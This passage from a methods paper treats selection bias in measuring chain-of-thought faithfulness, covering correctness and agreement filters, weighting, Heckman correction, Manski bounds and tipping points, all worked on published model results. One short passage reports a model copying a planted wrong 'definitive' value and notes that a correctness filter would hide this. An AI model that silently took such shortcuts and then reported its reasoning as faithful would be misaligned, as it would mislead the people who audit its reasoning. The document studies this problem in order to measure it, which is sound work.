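The filter raised the rate for all four models, but the intervals for DeepSeek-v4-pro and GLM-5.2 include zero. A pooled test of the four models showed a clear association between correctness and compliance. The association remained when Pan and Pan left out GLM-5.3, though the evidence was much weaker (p = 0.025).

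Four counts are enough to rebuild the GLM-5.3 result:

| | Compliant | Not compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer right | 299 | 216 | 515 |
| Original answer wrong | 208 | 277 | 485 |
| All questions | 507 | 493 | 1,000 |

The compliance rate is 58.1% (299 of 515) among correct answers, 42.9% (208 of 485) among wrong answers, and 50.7% (507 of 1,000) overall. Keeping only correct answers therefore raises the measured rate by 7.4 points. This increase equals the share of questions removed, 48.5%, multiplied by the difference of about 15.2 points between the rates for correct and wrong answers.

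Some positive gap is unsurprising with this test, because compliance means solving the changed problem, and a model that is good at such arithmetic will tend to do well on both versions. But arithmetic skill isn't the whole explanation, since another model, qwen3.8-max, solved all 20 of its original problems but only 12 of the changed ones.

### Where the gap came from

Harder problems could produce the gap by making both correct answers and compliance less common. Pan and Pan measured difficulty roughly by the number of editable operations in a problem. On problems with one editable operation, GLM-5.3 was right 75% of the time and compliant 92% of the time. On problems with eight, the figures were 36% and 41%.

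If each correctly answered problem had the average compliance rate of all problems with the same number of operations, correct answers would average 53.8%. That is 3.1 points above the rate for all questions, which accounts for 42.8% of the gap. The other 4.2 points arise because correct answers had higher compliance than wrong ones even among problems with the same number of operations.

The 42.8% figure (95% interval 27% to 69%) is descriptive and does not estimate what difficulty caused. When Pan and Pan grouped the same problems by how far the edit moved the right answer, the share fell to 26.6%. The number of operations is also an imperfect guide to difficulty, since compliance rose again to 55% on problems with eleven operations. When they weighted the correct answers to match the full set's operation counts, the gap shrank by only 23% to 34%, depending on how they calculated the weights.

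Collider bias could in principle account for some of the rest. A model might reach the right answer by using its written reasoning or by taking a shortcut, so selecting only correct answers could create a correlation between the two. To look for shortcuts, Pan and Pan planted a suggested value in some problems. They detected no case in which a model used it under neutral wording.

That result doesn't rule out shortcuts, because 72% of the suggested values were right and the detector would miss a model that silently copied a right one. But the experiment gives no positive evidence for the collider path either. An idealised version of Pan and Pan's shortcut model predicts a gap of 47.7 points for GLM-5.3, more than six times the gap they observed.

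Stronger wording did produce shortcuts: when Pan and Pan told DeepSeek-v4-pro to rely on a "definitive" value that was wrong, it did so in all 12 cases they could score. A correctness filter would remove all 12 and so hide the behaviour completely. These small follow-up tests used different services from the main experiment, so they can't explain its gaps.

Compliance after a wrong answer is also hard to interpret. Suppose the model miscalculates A × 2 in the original problem. The changed version supplies a value for B, so the model may now answer correctly only because it no longer has to do that step. Compliance followed between 38% and 51% of the originally wrong answers. If many of these cases arose this way, the compliance rate over all questions overstates faithfulness.

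Missing responses had a smaller effect. Pan and Pan counted them as non-compliant, and leaving them out lowered the GLM-5.3 gap from 7.36 to 7.14 points.

### Evidence beyond arithmetic

All the gaps in the main experiment come from arithmetic problems. Pan and Pan also tried logic circuits, but GLM-5.3 solved 99.5% of them, so the filter removed almost nothing.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* allows a similar calculation for other kinds of question, with human labels for 1,303 chains about logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. People judged 86.4% of the chains with correct answers faithful (682 of 789), compared with 54.7% of those with wrong answers (281 of 514). The rate over all the chains is 73.9%, so keeping only those with correct answers would raise it by 12.5 points. Part of that difference could come from the labels, if people were quicker to call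 bad reasoning unfaithful.

Other measures don't show a consistent pattern. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how far each step depends on earlier text that doesn't logically support it. For Qwen3-30B, chains with wrong answers tended to be slightly less faithful on two sets of mathematics problems but slightly more faithful on questions that require combining facts from several sources. Both differences reversed when they scored only the final answer step.

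A correctness filter may even lower the rate on some tests. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in a chain, made the model continue from there and checked whether it ended with a wrong answer. They used only questions the model had first answered correctly, because a wrong final answer would otherwise show little. Gemma-2-9B followed the error in 3.9% of continuations on school arithmetic (where its accuracy was 86.5%), 22.3% on MMLU (74.8% accuracy) and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks (57.9% accuracy).

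Written reasoning thus had more influence where the model was less accurate, and a correctness filter removes more questions from those tasks. The average of the three rates is 28.2% when weighted by the number of questions that passed the filter and 29.9% when weighted by the number of questions asked. The second figure assumes that the excluded questions in each dataset resemble the included ones, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

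### From a correctness gap to an agreement gap

The formula for the selection gap applies to both filters, so Pan and Pan's results make it credible that filtering can change a published rate by several points. They don't show how much an agreement filter changes it, or in which direction.

The two filters differ most in how they treat chains that change the model's answer. The counts inferred for Phi-3 on Sports, where every question has two possible answers, show how many questions this can involve. The last column gives invented results for a test that can score every chain.

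| | Questions | Agreement filter | Correctness filter | Chains scored faithful (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 127 | Keeps | Keeps | 64 |
| Both answers wrong | 36 | Keeps | Removes | 18 |
| Chain corrected the answer | 53 | Removes | Keeps | 42 |
| Chain spoiled the answer | 12 | Removes | Removes | 5 |

In this example, 129 of 228 chains are faithful, or 56.6%. The correctness filter gives 106 of 180, or 58.9%, which is 2.3 points too high. The agreement filter gives 82 of 163, or 50.3%, which is 6.3 points too low. The errors go in opposite directions mainly because only the correctness filter keeps the 53 chains that turned a wrong answer into a right one. A test that looks for an effect on the answer may well score those chains as faithful.

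The size of a correctness gap also can't be used to estimate the gap between questions where the reasoned and direct answers agree and those where they disagree. GLM-5.3's compliance rate differed by 15.2 points between right and wrong answers, but Pan and Pan don't report direct answers, so their data don't support using that figure for agreement. If the figure did apply, removing 16.5% of questions, as the agreement filter apparently did for LLaMA-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, would change the measured rate by 2.5 points. Pan and Pan's arithmetic problems would be a good place to measure the actual difference, because compliance can be scored on every question, whether or not the two answers agree.

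## Correcting the estimate by measuring more or by weighting

The most direct way to correct the estimate is to score the excluded questions too. Pan and Pan recommend this wherever a test can handle every question, and most tests can. A researcher can then report the rate among questions where the reasoned and direct answers agree, the rate among those where they differ, and the size of each group. Readers can then calculate the all-items rate and see how much the groups differ, which the all-items rate alone would not show.

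### Scoring every question

Sun and colleagues timed six measures on an A100 graphics processor, averaging over three models and two datasets.

| Measure | What the researcher does | Works where the answers differ | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | Replaces the chain with dots | Yes | 0.042 seconds |
| Early answering | Cuts the chain short | Yes | 0.043 seconds |
| Adding mistakes | Inserts an error into the chain | Yes | 3.88 seconds |
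| Paraphrasing | Rewords part of the chain | Yes | 5.42 seconds |
| CC-SHAP | Compares which parts of the prompt influence the answer and the chain | Yes | 5 minutes |
| Unlearning | Erases each step from the model and asks for a direct answer | No | 20 minutes |

At these speeds, the mistake test would take about two and a half minutes on the 38 ARC-Challenge questions that the filter removed for LLaMA-3-8B, and CC-SHAP would take about three hours.

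The filler-token test takes little compute but doesn't add much here, because it nearly measures agreement itself. Most questions where the reasoned and direct answers differ would probably pass, and most where they agree would fail. The mistake test, paraphrasing and CC-SHAP are more informative because they do more than remove the reasoning.

The unlearning test is the exception in the table, but comparing reasoned answers before and after unlearning, as Tutek and colleagues suggest, would remove the restriction.

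When a measure is slow, a random sample of the disagreeing questions is enough. In the earlier example with 10,000 questions, the 3,200 faithful chains among the 8,000 agreeing questions make up 32% of the test set, and the other 2,000 questions have no scores. Suppose the researcher scores a random 200 of these and finds 100 faithful chains. The estimated all-items rate is 32% + 0.2 × 50%, or 42%. The margin of error on the 50% is about 7 points, but it applies to only a fifth of the questions, so the margin on the 42% is about 1.4 points. With CC-SHAP, scoring the sample would take about 17 hours, while scoring all 2,000 questions would take about a week.

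A complete set of scores removes the selection problem but not the measure's own errors. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares several measures with human judgements of individual chains using kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. On logic questions, the mistake test scored between 6 and 30 across four models, and early answering scored between −15 and 13.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* adds that a measure's reliability can depend on whether the model answered correctly. When the answer was wrong, none of the automatic metrics it tested could detectably separate faithful from unfaithful chains. A language model prompted to judge the chains did better, with an AUC of 0.83 for right answers and 0.68 for wrong ones. If the share of wrong answers differs between agreeing and disagreeing questions, part of any difference between their measured rates may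 come from this uneven reliability. Splitting each group by correctness would help show whether it does.

### Weighting and standardisation

Sometimes researchers can't score the missing questions, for instance because a study published only the filtered scores and the model is no longer available. They can still try to estimate the all-items rate if they know something about all the questions.

In this invented test set, 60% of the questions are easy and 40% are hard.

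| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Reasoned and direct answers agree | 540 (90%) | 200 (50%) | 740 (74%) |
| Faithful chains among the agreeing questions | 162 (30%) | 120 (60%) | 282 (38.1%) |

The filtered rate of 38.1% gives too little weight to hard questions, which make up 40% of the test set but only 27% of the questions where the reasoned and direct answers agree.

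*Standardisation* applies the rate observed in each group to the whole group. If 30% of the 600 easy chains and 60% of the 400 hard chains are faithful, the total is 180 + 240 = 420 of 1,000, or 42%.

*Inverse probability weighting* reaches the same figure by counting some of the scored questions more than once. *Comparison of methods for assessing effects of risk factors on disease progression* explains the idea with people who have a 25% chance of entering a dataset. Only a quarter of them appear in it, so each one counts as four. In the example, each agreeing easy question counts as 1 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11 questions, and each agreeing hard question as 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2:

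*Weighted rate* = (162 × 1.11 + 120 × 2) ÷ (540 × 1.11 + 200 × 2) = 420 ÷ 1,000 = 42%

The two methods match here because both use the same two groups. With many characteristics, a researcher usually has to fit a statistical model. Weighting needs a model that predicts agreement, while standardisation needs one that predicts the faithfulness score, so they can give different results if either model is wrong.

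Both methods rest on two assumptions, which *Data integration in causal inference* calls *selection exchangeability* and *selection positivity*. Exchangeability means that agreement is unrelated to the score among questions with the same recorded characteristics. Positivity means that every such group of questions has some chance of agreement, so that the questions whose answers agree can represent the rest of their group.

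Even when positivity holds, weighted estimates can be unstable if some cases have a very small chance of being measured. A study of patients tested for respiratory viruses, *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization*, used weights to account for doctors ordering certain blood tests for only some patients. For one heart marker, 626 cases had an estimated chance below 1% of getting the test, and only three of them got it. Weighting raised the estimated rate of positive results from 9.28% to 10.87%. When the researchers capped the most extreme weights, the estimate fell to 8.54%, so the direction of the correction depended on how they treated a few cases.

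Researchers can check for this problem by calculating the *effective sample size*:

*Effective sample size* = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

In the easy-and-hard example, the 740 agreeing questions, once weighted, carry about as much information as 682 unweighted ones. If the reasoned and direct answers agreed on only 5% of the hard questions, 20 questions would have to represent all 400, and the effective sample size would fall to about 115.

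### When similar questions are not similar enough

Exchangeability is the harder assumption to defend. Suppose that 180 of the 200 disagreeing hard questions (90%) have faithful chains, as do 18 of the 60 disagreeing easy questions (30%, the same rate as the other easy questions). The true rate across all items is then (282 + 180 + 18) ÷ 1,000, or 48%. Weighting still gives 42%, because it applies the 60% rate from the agreeing hard questions to the disagreeing ones.

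Weighting at least moves the estimate in the right direction in that case, but it can also make the error larger. If only 40 of the 200 disagreeing hard questions had faithful chains, the true rate would be 34%. The filtered rate of 38.1% would then be about 4 points too high, and the weighted rate would be 8 points too high.

The scores on the agreeing questions are the same in all these cases, so analyzing them cannot show which case is true. The 90% case is plausible for a measure that responds to the chain's influence, because writing the chain has often changed the answer on the disagreeing questions.

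Finer groups could make exchangeability more believable. A researcher might sort questions by subject, number of options, length of chain and how strongly the model prefers one option when it answers directly. But finer groups also make positivity more likely to fail. If yes-or-no questions are sorted by whether the direct answer and the reasoned answer are each right, one group contains the questions where only the reasoned answer is right. The two answers always differ in that group, so none of its questions pass the filter. For Phi-3 on Sports, the group apparently contains 53 questions, and nothing in the filtered sample can represent them.

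Nor can weighting give meaning to the unlearning test's scores on disagreeing questions.

### Using the probability of agreement

Under greedy decoding, a question's reasoned and direct answers either always match or never do, so the 90% and 50% in the example are rates for groups of questions, not for single questions.

A researcher can estimate each question's probability of agreement by sampling many reasoned and direct answers and recording how often they match. The faithfulness score can then be plotted against that probability. If chains on questions with 20% agreement pass the mistake test far more often than chains on questions with 80% agreement, the chains that the filter removes differ systematically from those it keeps.

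Estimating the probability that the reasoned and direct answers agree takes a fair number of samples. With 40 independent pairs of answers, the margin of error on a probability near 50% is about 15 points. The direct answers can take less compute. Tutek and colleagues obtained theirs by reading the probability that the model assigned to each option's letter. If a chain ends in C, the chance that a sampled direct answer agrees with it is the probability assigned to C.

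Like the covariance in the selection gap, the weights must be calculated for each chain, not each question. Suppose that on every question a model's direct answer is D 90% of the time and C 10% of the time, while half its chains lead to C and half to D. The chains that lead to C all pass the mistake test and those that lead to D all fail, so the true rate is 50%.

| | Chains | Agree with a sampled direct answer | Weight | Weighted count |
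|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain for C (passes) | 500 | 50 | 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 | 500 |
| Chain for D (fails) | 500 | 450 | 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11 | 500 |

The filtered rate is 50 of 500, or 10%. Every question has the same average probability of agreement, 50%, so weighting by question leaves the estimate at 10%. Weighting by chain gives the correct rate of 50%.

Weighting by chain works because a random draw determines which chains agree. Given a chain's answer, whether the sampled direct answer matches it is independent of the chain's score on the mistake test. Exchangeability therefore holds by design, which is an advantage over sorting questions into easy and hard.

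Weighting still requires positivity, meaning that every chain must have some chance of passing the filter. If the model never answered C directly, no chain for C would pass, and no weight could restore those chains. If it answered C directly 1% of the time, each chain for C that passed would get a weight of 100. The chains that change the model's answer most decisively are therefore the hardest to recover. Sampling also changes the estimand from faithfulness on the single chain that greedy decoding produces to faithfulness across the varied chains that the model writes at a given temperature.

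The probability that the reasoned and direct answers agree is more informative than a yes-or-no label, so researchers who already sample repeated answers should report it. It is useful for weighting mainly when a model's answers often vary between samples.

### Heckman's selection model

Weighting assumes that the recorded characteristics account for any link between agreement and the score. In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a method that allows for unrecorded influences on both. It is typically used to estimate what people could earn when wages are known only for those who have jobs. People who would earn little may be less likely to take a job, for reasons that surveys don't record.

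Applied to agreement, the method has two steps. The researcher first uses all the questions to predict the probability of agreement from their characteristics, and converts each probability into a correction term, λ. The second step uses only the agreeing questions and estimates how their scores depend on their characteristics and on λ:

*Average score of agreeing questions of one kind* = *average score of all questions of that kind* + *c* × λ

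The term λ measures how strongly the filter selects on unrecorded influences. It is about 0.20 for questions with a 90% chance of agreement and 0.80 for those with a 50% chance. The coefficient *c* is positive if the unrecorded influences that raise the chance of agreement also raise faithfulness, and negative if they lower it. Subtracting *c* × λ gives the corrected average for each kind of question.

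The basic model assumes that the unrecorded influences follow a joint normal distribution. It suits a continuous score, such as the drop in an answer's probability, better than a pass-or-fail result, for which statisticians use a related model.

In the easy-and-hard example, the method cannot determine *c*. Difficulty and λ each take only two values and change together, so their effects cannot be separated. If *c* is zero, the all-items rate is 42%. If *c* is −13.8 percentage points, the corrected rates are about 33% for easy questions and 71% for hard ones, and the all-items rate is 48%. Both values of *c* fit the observed rates of 30% and 60% perfectly.

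To separate them convincingly, the researcher needs a variable that affects agreement but not the faithfulness score. Suppose a second prompt for the direct answer raises agreement on the 400 hard questions from 200 to 320, including all of the original 200. If the filtered rate for hard questions rises from 60% (120 of 200) to 67.5% (216 of 320), then 96 of the 120 added chains, or 80%, are faithful. This is evidence that questions less prone to agreement have more faithful chains, and the researcher can use the model to extend the pattern to the 80 questions where the answers still disagree.

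The wording of the direct prompt meets the requirement for the mistake test, because that test never uses the direct answer. But a researcher who can run new prompts on the model can usually also run the mistake test on every question, which makes Heckman's method unnecessary. A correction would be more valuable for the unlearning test, but the wording doesn't meet the requirement there. The unlearning test scores changes in the direct answer, so a prompt that alters that answer can also alter how easily unlearning changes it. The order of the options has the same problem.

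Question characteristics such as subject, length and number of options are no better, because they all affect how hard a question is, and difficulty probably affects both agreement and faithfulness. Without a suitable variable, the estimate of *c* depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, which nobody can check for the missing scores.

### Testing a correction

A researcher can test a correction for selection without knowing which chains are faithful. They score every question with a measure such as the mistake test, hide the scores of the disagreeing questions, apply the correction, and compare the estimate with the rate over all questions. When Pan and Pan tested their weighting for a correctness filter this way, it removed at most about a third of the gap. The same test for an agreement filter would also require direct answers.

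The unlearning test has no full rate to compare a corrected estimate with, so checking a correction requires an independent record of which chains are faithful. Yoav Gur-Arieh, Ana Marasović and Mor Geva built a benchmark, Bona Fide, to supply one in 2026. According to Pan and Pan, its ground truth comes from cases where the model either answered correctly outright or followed a wrong hint. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* reports that some measures that alter the chain did worse than chance against this ground truth. Even a perfect correction for selection would leave such a measure estimating something other than faithfulness.

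Researchers could probably use Bona Fide to test a correction if they collected direct answers for its cases. They would keep the known labels only where the direct and reasoned answers agree, apply weighting, and check whether the result matches the share of faithful chains in the whole benchmark. The cases where the answers agree and the cases where they differ would each need to include both faithful and unfaithful chains. The benchmark leaves out questions that the model got wrong without following a hint, so a correction that works there might fail on an ordinary test set.

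*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) presents another benchmark, which creates its ground truth by editing facts stored in models. One version of a model might be edited to treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both answer "no", but an explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful only to the first. The measures tested often did no better than chance at scoring the faithful explanation higher. The design is good for judging measures but poorly suited to testing a correction for agreement, because it deliberately holds the answer constant while the reasons change.

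The human labels in *FaithCoT-Bench* cover chains that four models wrote for ordinary test questions, with both right and wrong answers. Two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, are openly available, so researchers could still collect their direct answers. They could then weight the labels from cases where the direct and reasoned answers agree, and check whether the weighted estimate matches the share of all these models' labeled chains that people judged faithful. That share may differ from the share that are actually faithful.

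## Bounds on the rate over all questions

Weighting and Heckman's model both rely on an assumption about the excluded questions. The economist Charles Manski starts with what a researcher can conclude from the data without assuming anything about the missing scores, which is usually a range instead of a single figure.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes an example that Manski used in 1989. Researchers interview a sample of homeless people and want to know what share have a home six months later, but by then they can find only some of them. Assuming that everyone they couldn't find has a home gives the highest possible share, and assuming that none of them do gives the lowest.

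### Worst-case bounds

For a test set, the researcher first scores every excluded question as unfaithful, then scores every one as faithful. In the earlier formula, the all-items rate is *a* × *F* + (1 − *a*) × *D*, where *a* is the share of questions with agreement, *F* the filtered rate and *D* the rate among the disagreeing questions. Setting the unknown *D* to 0 and then to 1 gives the bounds:

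*Lowest rate* = *a* × *F*

*Highest rate* = *a* × *F* + (1 − *a*)

The two bounds differ by 1 − *a*, the share of questions that the filter removed. Manski's *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) gives the same result for the probability of any event when some outcomes are missing.

The next table applies the formulas to the unlearning test on ARC-Challenge, using the counts inferred from Tutek and colleagues' published percentages. The lowest rate is the number of passing chains divided by 230, and the highest adds the number of excluded questions to the passing chains before dividing by 230.

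| Model | Passed, of agreeing questions | Excluded | Filtered rate | Range over all 230 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 76 of 192 | 38 | 39.6% | 33.0% to 49.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 of 177 | 53 | 64.4% | 49.6% to 72.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 76 of 190 | 40 | 40.0% | 33.0% to 50.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 82 of 210 | 20 | 39.0% | 35.7% to 44.3% |

Llama-3.2-3B has a higher pass rate than LLaMA-3-8B in every case but one. If all 38 of LLaMA-3-8B's excluded chains passed and none of Llama-3.2-3B's 53 did, the two would tie at 114 passes out of 230. The ranges for the other three models overlap too much to support a ranking.

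These ranges assume that a faithfulness score is meaningful on the excluded questions, but the unlearning test does not define one there. Any extension of the test that passes or fails each excluded chain and keeps the existing scores would put LLaMA-3-8B's rate between 33.0% and 49.6%. An extension that also rescored the agreeing questions, for example by comparing reasoned answers before and after unlearning, could give a rate outside that range.

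The ranges also describe the share of chains that pass the test. The test passes some unfaithful chains and fails some faithful ones, so the share of faithful chains could lie outside the ranges.

### Unlearning compared with mistake insertion

The mistake test is meaningful for every question, so its range does not need this condition. Comparing the two ranges shows whether more chains would still pass the unlearning test than the mistake test if the excluded questions were counted.

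| Model, ARC-Challenge | Unlearning test | Mistake test | Do the ranges overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 33.0% to 49.6% | 13.5% to 30.0% | No |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.6% to 72.6% | 23.9% to 47.0% | No |
| Mistral-7B | 33.0% to 50.4% | 26.1% to 43.5% | Yes |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.7% to 44.3% | 25.2% to 33.9% | No |

For Mistral-7B, 76 of the 190 agreeing chains passed the unlearning test and 60 passed the mistake test. The filter removed 40 questions, so including them could reverse this difference of 16. For the other three models, more chains would pass the unlearning test than the mistake test even if every removed chain failed the unlearning test and passed the mistake test.

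ARC-Challenge is the most favourable dataset for this comparison. Of the 12 combinations of model and dataset where the unlearning rate was more than one point higher, the lead is certain in only four: the three on ARC-Challenge and LLaMA-3-8B on OpenBookQA. For Mistral-7B on OpenBookQA, the worst case is a tie, because the unlearning test leads by 45 chains and the filter removed 45 questions. In the remaining seven, enough questions are missing to reverse the order, although the counts for two are uncertain. The mistake test has a certain lead only for Phi-3 on StrategyQA, where it passed 94 chains, the unlearning test passed 42, and the filter removed 41 questions.

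Tutek and colleagues suggest that contextual tests may underestimate faithfulness. This suggestion therefore has firm support on ARC-Challenge but much less elsewhere, assuming the two tests measure the same thing.

### Narrowing the range by assumption

An assumption about the excluded questions can narrow the range, but stronger assumptions give more powerful conclusions that deserve less belief. Manski (2026) calls this the law of decreasing credibility in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. Using the filtered rate as the rate over all questions is the extreme case, because it assumes that the excluded chains pass at exactly the same rate as the others. Manski notes that assumptions about missing outcomes are non-refutable, meaning the observed outcomes can never contradict them.

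A weaker assumption is that chains on disagreeing questions are, on average, at least as faithful as those on agreeing questions, though some may still be unfaithful. This is called a monotone assumption because it fixes only the direction of the difference. The filtered rate is then the lower bound on the rate over all questions, which narrows LLaMA-3-8B's range from 33.0–49.6% to 39.6–49.6%.

The assumption is fairly plausible for the mistake test, unless many of the disagreements come from questions where the model was almost evenly split between two options. If it holds, LLaMA-3-8B's rate on that test would be between 16.1% and 30.0%.

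For the unlearning test, whether the disagreeing chains should score higher or lower than the rest depends on what a score on the excluded questions would mean. If a chain counts as faithful when it helped to produce the reasoned answer, the disagreeing chains may well score higher, and 39.6–49.6% is a reasonable range. But the existing test compares the chain with the knowledge behind the *direct* answer, which a chain for a different answer probably describes poorly. Under that definition, the disagreeing chains should score lower, and the range is 33.0–39.6%. Someone who adopts the monotone assumption without stating which definition they use could choose the wrong range.

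Another option is to limit the size of the difference without fixing its direction. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) assumes that the average of the unseen values is within some distance *K* of the average of the seen ones. For a faithfulness rate, this gives:

*All-items rate* = *F* ± (1 − *a*) × *K*

If the excluded chains' pass rate is within 20 percentage points of the filtered rate, LLaMA-3-8B's all-items rate is between 36.3% and 42.9%.

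The hard part is choosing *K*. In a small example from the same work, a researcher sees three of six values, 0.1, 0 and 0.2, which average 0.1. All six average 0.417, so the three unseen values average about 0.73. If the researcher had looked at the three small values and chosen a *K* of 0.3, it would have been far too low.

Chance variation sets a rough minimum for *K*. If the filter had removed 38 of LLaMA-3-8B's 230 questions at random, the pass rates of the kept and removed chains would differ by up to about 17 points in 95% of cases. The filter does not remove questions at random, so a *K* much below 17 points would be hard to defend.

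Several studies of the same chains can also narrow the range. In Manski's example, three clinicians treat similar patients, and the data limit the survival rate to 40–70% for the first, 20–60% for the second, and 50–100% for the third. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must lie between 50% and 60%, where the ranges overlap.

Suppose two laboratories run the mistake test on the same 230 chains but use different prompts for the direct answer. The first keeps 192 chains and finds 31 passes, so its range is 13.5% to 30.0%. The second keeps 150 and finds 40 passes, so its range is 17.4% to 52.2%. The rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 17.4% and 30.0%. The ranges can be combined because the mistake test never uses the direct answer, so changing the direct prompt changes which chains each laboratory keeps but not which chains pass. This would not work for the unlearning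 test, which does use the direct answer.

### Tipping points

Readers often want to know whether a particular conclusion would survive, and for that they don't need the whole range. A *tipping-point analysis* finds how the excluded questions would have to score to overturn it:

*Tipping rate* = (*target rate* × *all questions* − *passing chains*) ÷ *excluded questions*

The next table does this for five conclusions a reader might draw from the filtered rates on ARC-Challenge. The first four concern only the unlearning test.

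| Conclusion about all 230 questions | What would overturn it |
|---|---|
| Fewer than half of LLaMA-3-8B's chains pass | Nothing, since 38 passes out of 38 would give 49.6% |
| Fewer than half of Mistral-7B's chains pass | At least 39 of the 40 excluded chains pass |
| More than half of Llama-3.2-3B's chains pass | At most 1 of the 53 excluded chains passes |
| LLaMA-3-8B's rate is within 5 points of 39.6% | At most 3, or at least 27, of the 38 excluded chains pass |
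| Mistral-7B passes the unlearning test more often than the mistake test | At least 16 more of the 40 excluded chains pass the mistake test than the unlearning test |

The second and third conclusions could be wrong, but only if the results on the excluded questions were extraordinary. The fourth is less secure, because a measure that responds strongly to the chain's influence could plausibly pass 27 of the 38 chains that the filter removed.

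In the last row, the unlearning test would lose its lead only if the mistake test's pass rate on the excluded questions were at least 40 points higher than the unlearning test's. On the agreeing questions, it was 8 points lower. A researcher could run the mistake test on the 40 excluded chains in a few minutes, and the result could settle the comparison. If 15 or fewer passed, the unlearning test would stay ahead even if none of those chains passed it.

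To reject the conclusion, readers would have to believe that the excluded questions reach the tipping point. They can judge how plausible that is from what they know about the questions, but the tipping point does not give its probability.

### Bounds for other questions

Statisticians have published many kinds of bounds, and some that look suitable for a faithfulness rate answer a different question.

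*Interval estimation of population means* (Aronow and Lee, 2013) shows how to bound a population average when the chance of selection is unknown but lies between two stated limits. The method uses the same weights as inverse probability weighting but lets each one vary within the range those limits allow. To find the highest possible rate, the researcher gives every passing chain the largest weight and every failing chain the smallest, then swaps the weights to find the lowest.

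Suppose that no ARC-Challenge chain is more than twice as likely as another to be kept by the agreement filter. LLaMA-3-8B has 76 passes and 116 failures. Counting each pass twice gives a rate of 57% (152 ÷ 268), and counting each failure twice gives 25% (76 ÷ 308). This range is wider than the worst-case range, despite the extra assumption, because the calculation ignores that only 38 questions are missing. The method is better suited to samples where the number of missing items is unknown.

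Tudball, Zhao and colleagues show how to add such facts, including the response rate and population averages of other variables, in *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (2019). They used relatively few of these facts to obtain informative ranges for the effect of education on income in UK Biobank. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (2017) tightens Aronow and Lee's range by assuming that the distribution of outcomes has a regular shape, such as a symmetric one. This assumption might help with a graded score, but not with a pass-or-fail score.

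Like ordinary weighting, these methods require every question to have some chance of selection, so they apply only when the researcher samples the answers.

Comparing two groups with different selection rates requires another method. In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, Lee (2008; journal version 2009) studied whether Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, raised wages. A randomised trial had evaluated the programme, but only people with jobs have wages, and the programme itself affected who had a job. Lee's solution, now known as *Lee bounds*, is to find how many extra people one group has in work and remove that many from it, first from the top of the wage distribution and then from the bottom. The two results give a worst case and a best case for the programme's effect on the wages of people who would have worked either way.

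At week 90, Lee's range for the effect on wages was 4.2% to 4.3%, although about 54% of people had no wage to record. He reports that worst-case bounds without his assumptions ran from −75% to 80%. The key assumption is that the programme never puts some people into work and others out of it.

Lee's method applies to the two Llama models if they faced the same ARC-Challenge questions. If LLaMA-3-8B's reasoned and direct answers agree on every question where Llama-3.2-3B's do, LLaMA-3-8B has 15 extra questions (192 − 177). Removing 15 passing chains leaves it with 61 of 177, or 34.5%, and removing 15 failing chains leaves 76 of 177, or 42.9%. Llama-3.2-3B's rate on those 177 questions is 64.4%, which is 21 to 30 points higher. Without the assumption about agreement, the models might share as few as 139 questions and could tie on them, with 76 passes each.

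The assumption behind Lee bounds is doubtful for two separately built models. Anyone with the results for each question does not need it, because they can look up which questions both models share. Lee bounds are therefore useful mainly to readers who have only the published totals.

These bounds can also be wide for pass-or-fail outcomes. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment, estimated that its treatment raised the share of results scoring 20 or more by 15 percentage points on one task. Trimming 29.3% of the control group gave bounds from a 10-point fall to a 31-point rise, so the direction of the effect was uncertain. The experimenters also warned that the one-direction assumption was less clear-cut for that task. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) extends the method to treatments with many levels, which could suit a comparison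 of several model sizes.

Causal effects need a third kind of bound. Smith and VanderWeele (2019), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, limit how far selection can distort a risk ratio, the risk of an outcome with an exposure divided by the risk without it. Their main formula has the same form as the one that Banack and colleagues apply to the obesity paradox. They also derive a tipping point from it. Four numbers describe how strongly some unmeasured factor is related to the outcome and to selection, with and without the exposure. If all four are equal, selection can explain away an observed risk ratio *RR* only if each is at least:

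√*RR* + √(*RR* − √*RR*)

Smith and VanderWeele test this on a Brazilian study of the Zika virus and microcephaly, in which babies are born with unusually small heads. The study left out pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion, and it found an odds ratio of 73.1. In a study of that kind the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, so each number would have to be at least 16.6, which they consider implausible.

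If a study of agreeing questions finds that a training method doubles the share of faithful chains, the formula gives about 2.2, which a factor such as question difficulty could conceivably reach. *SelectionBias* (2023) describes software that calculates this bound and several later ones. None of these bounds applies to a single faithfulness rate, because such a rate is not a causal effect.

### Adding sampling error

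The worst-case ranges are exact for the 230 ARC-Challenge questions. A researcher who treats those questions as a random sample from a larger pool must also allow for sampling error, which widens each range at both ends.

Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, show that the allowance can be smaller than usual. A 95% interval normally extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, leaving a 2.5% risk of error at each end. But when the range is wide, the true rate can be close to only one end of it, so the researcher can accept a 5% risk at each end and use 1.645 standard errors. (Imbens and Manski give a correction that brings the figure back up to 1.96 as the range shrinks to a point.)

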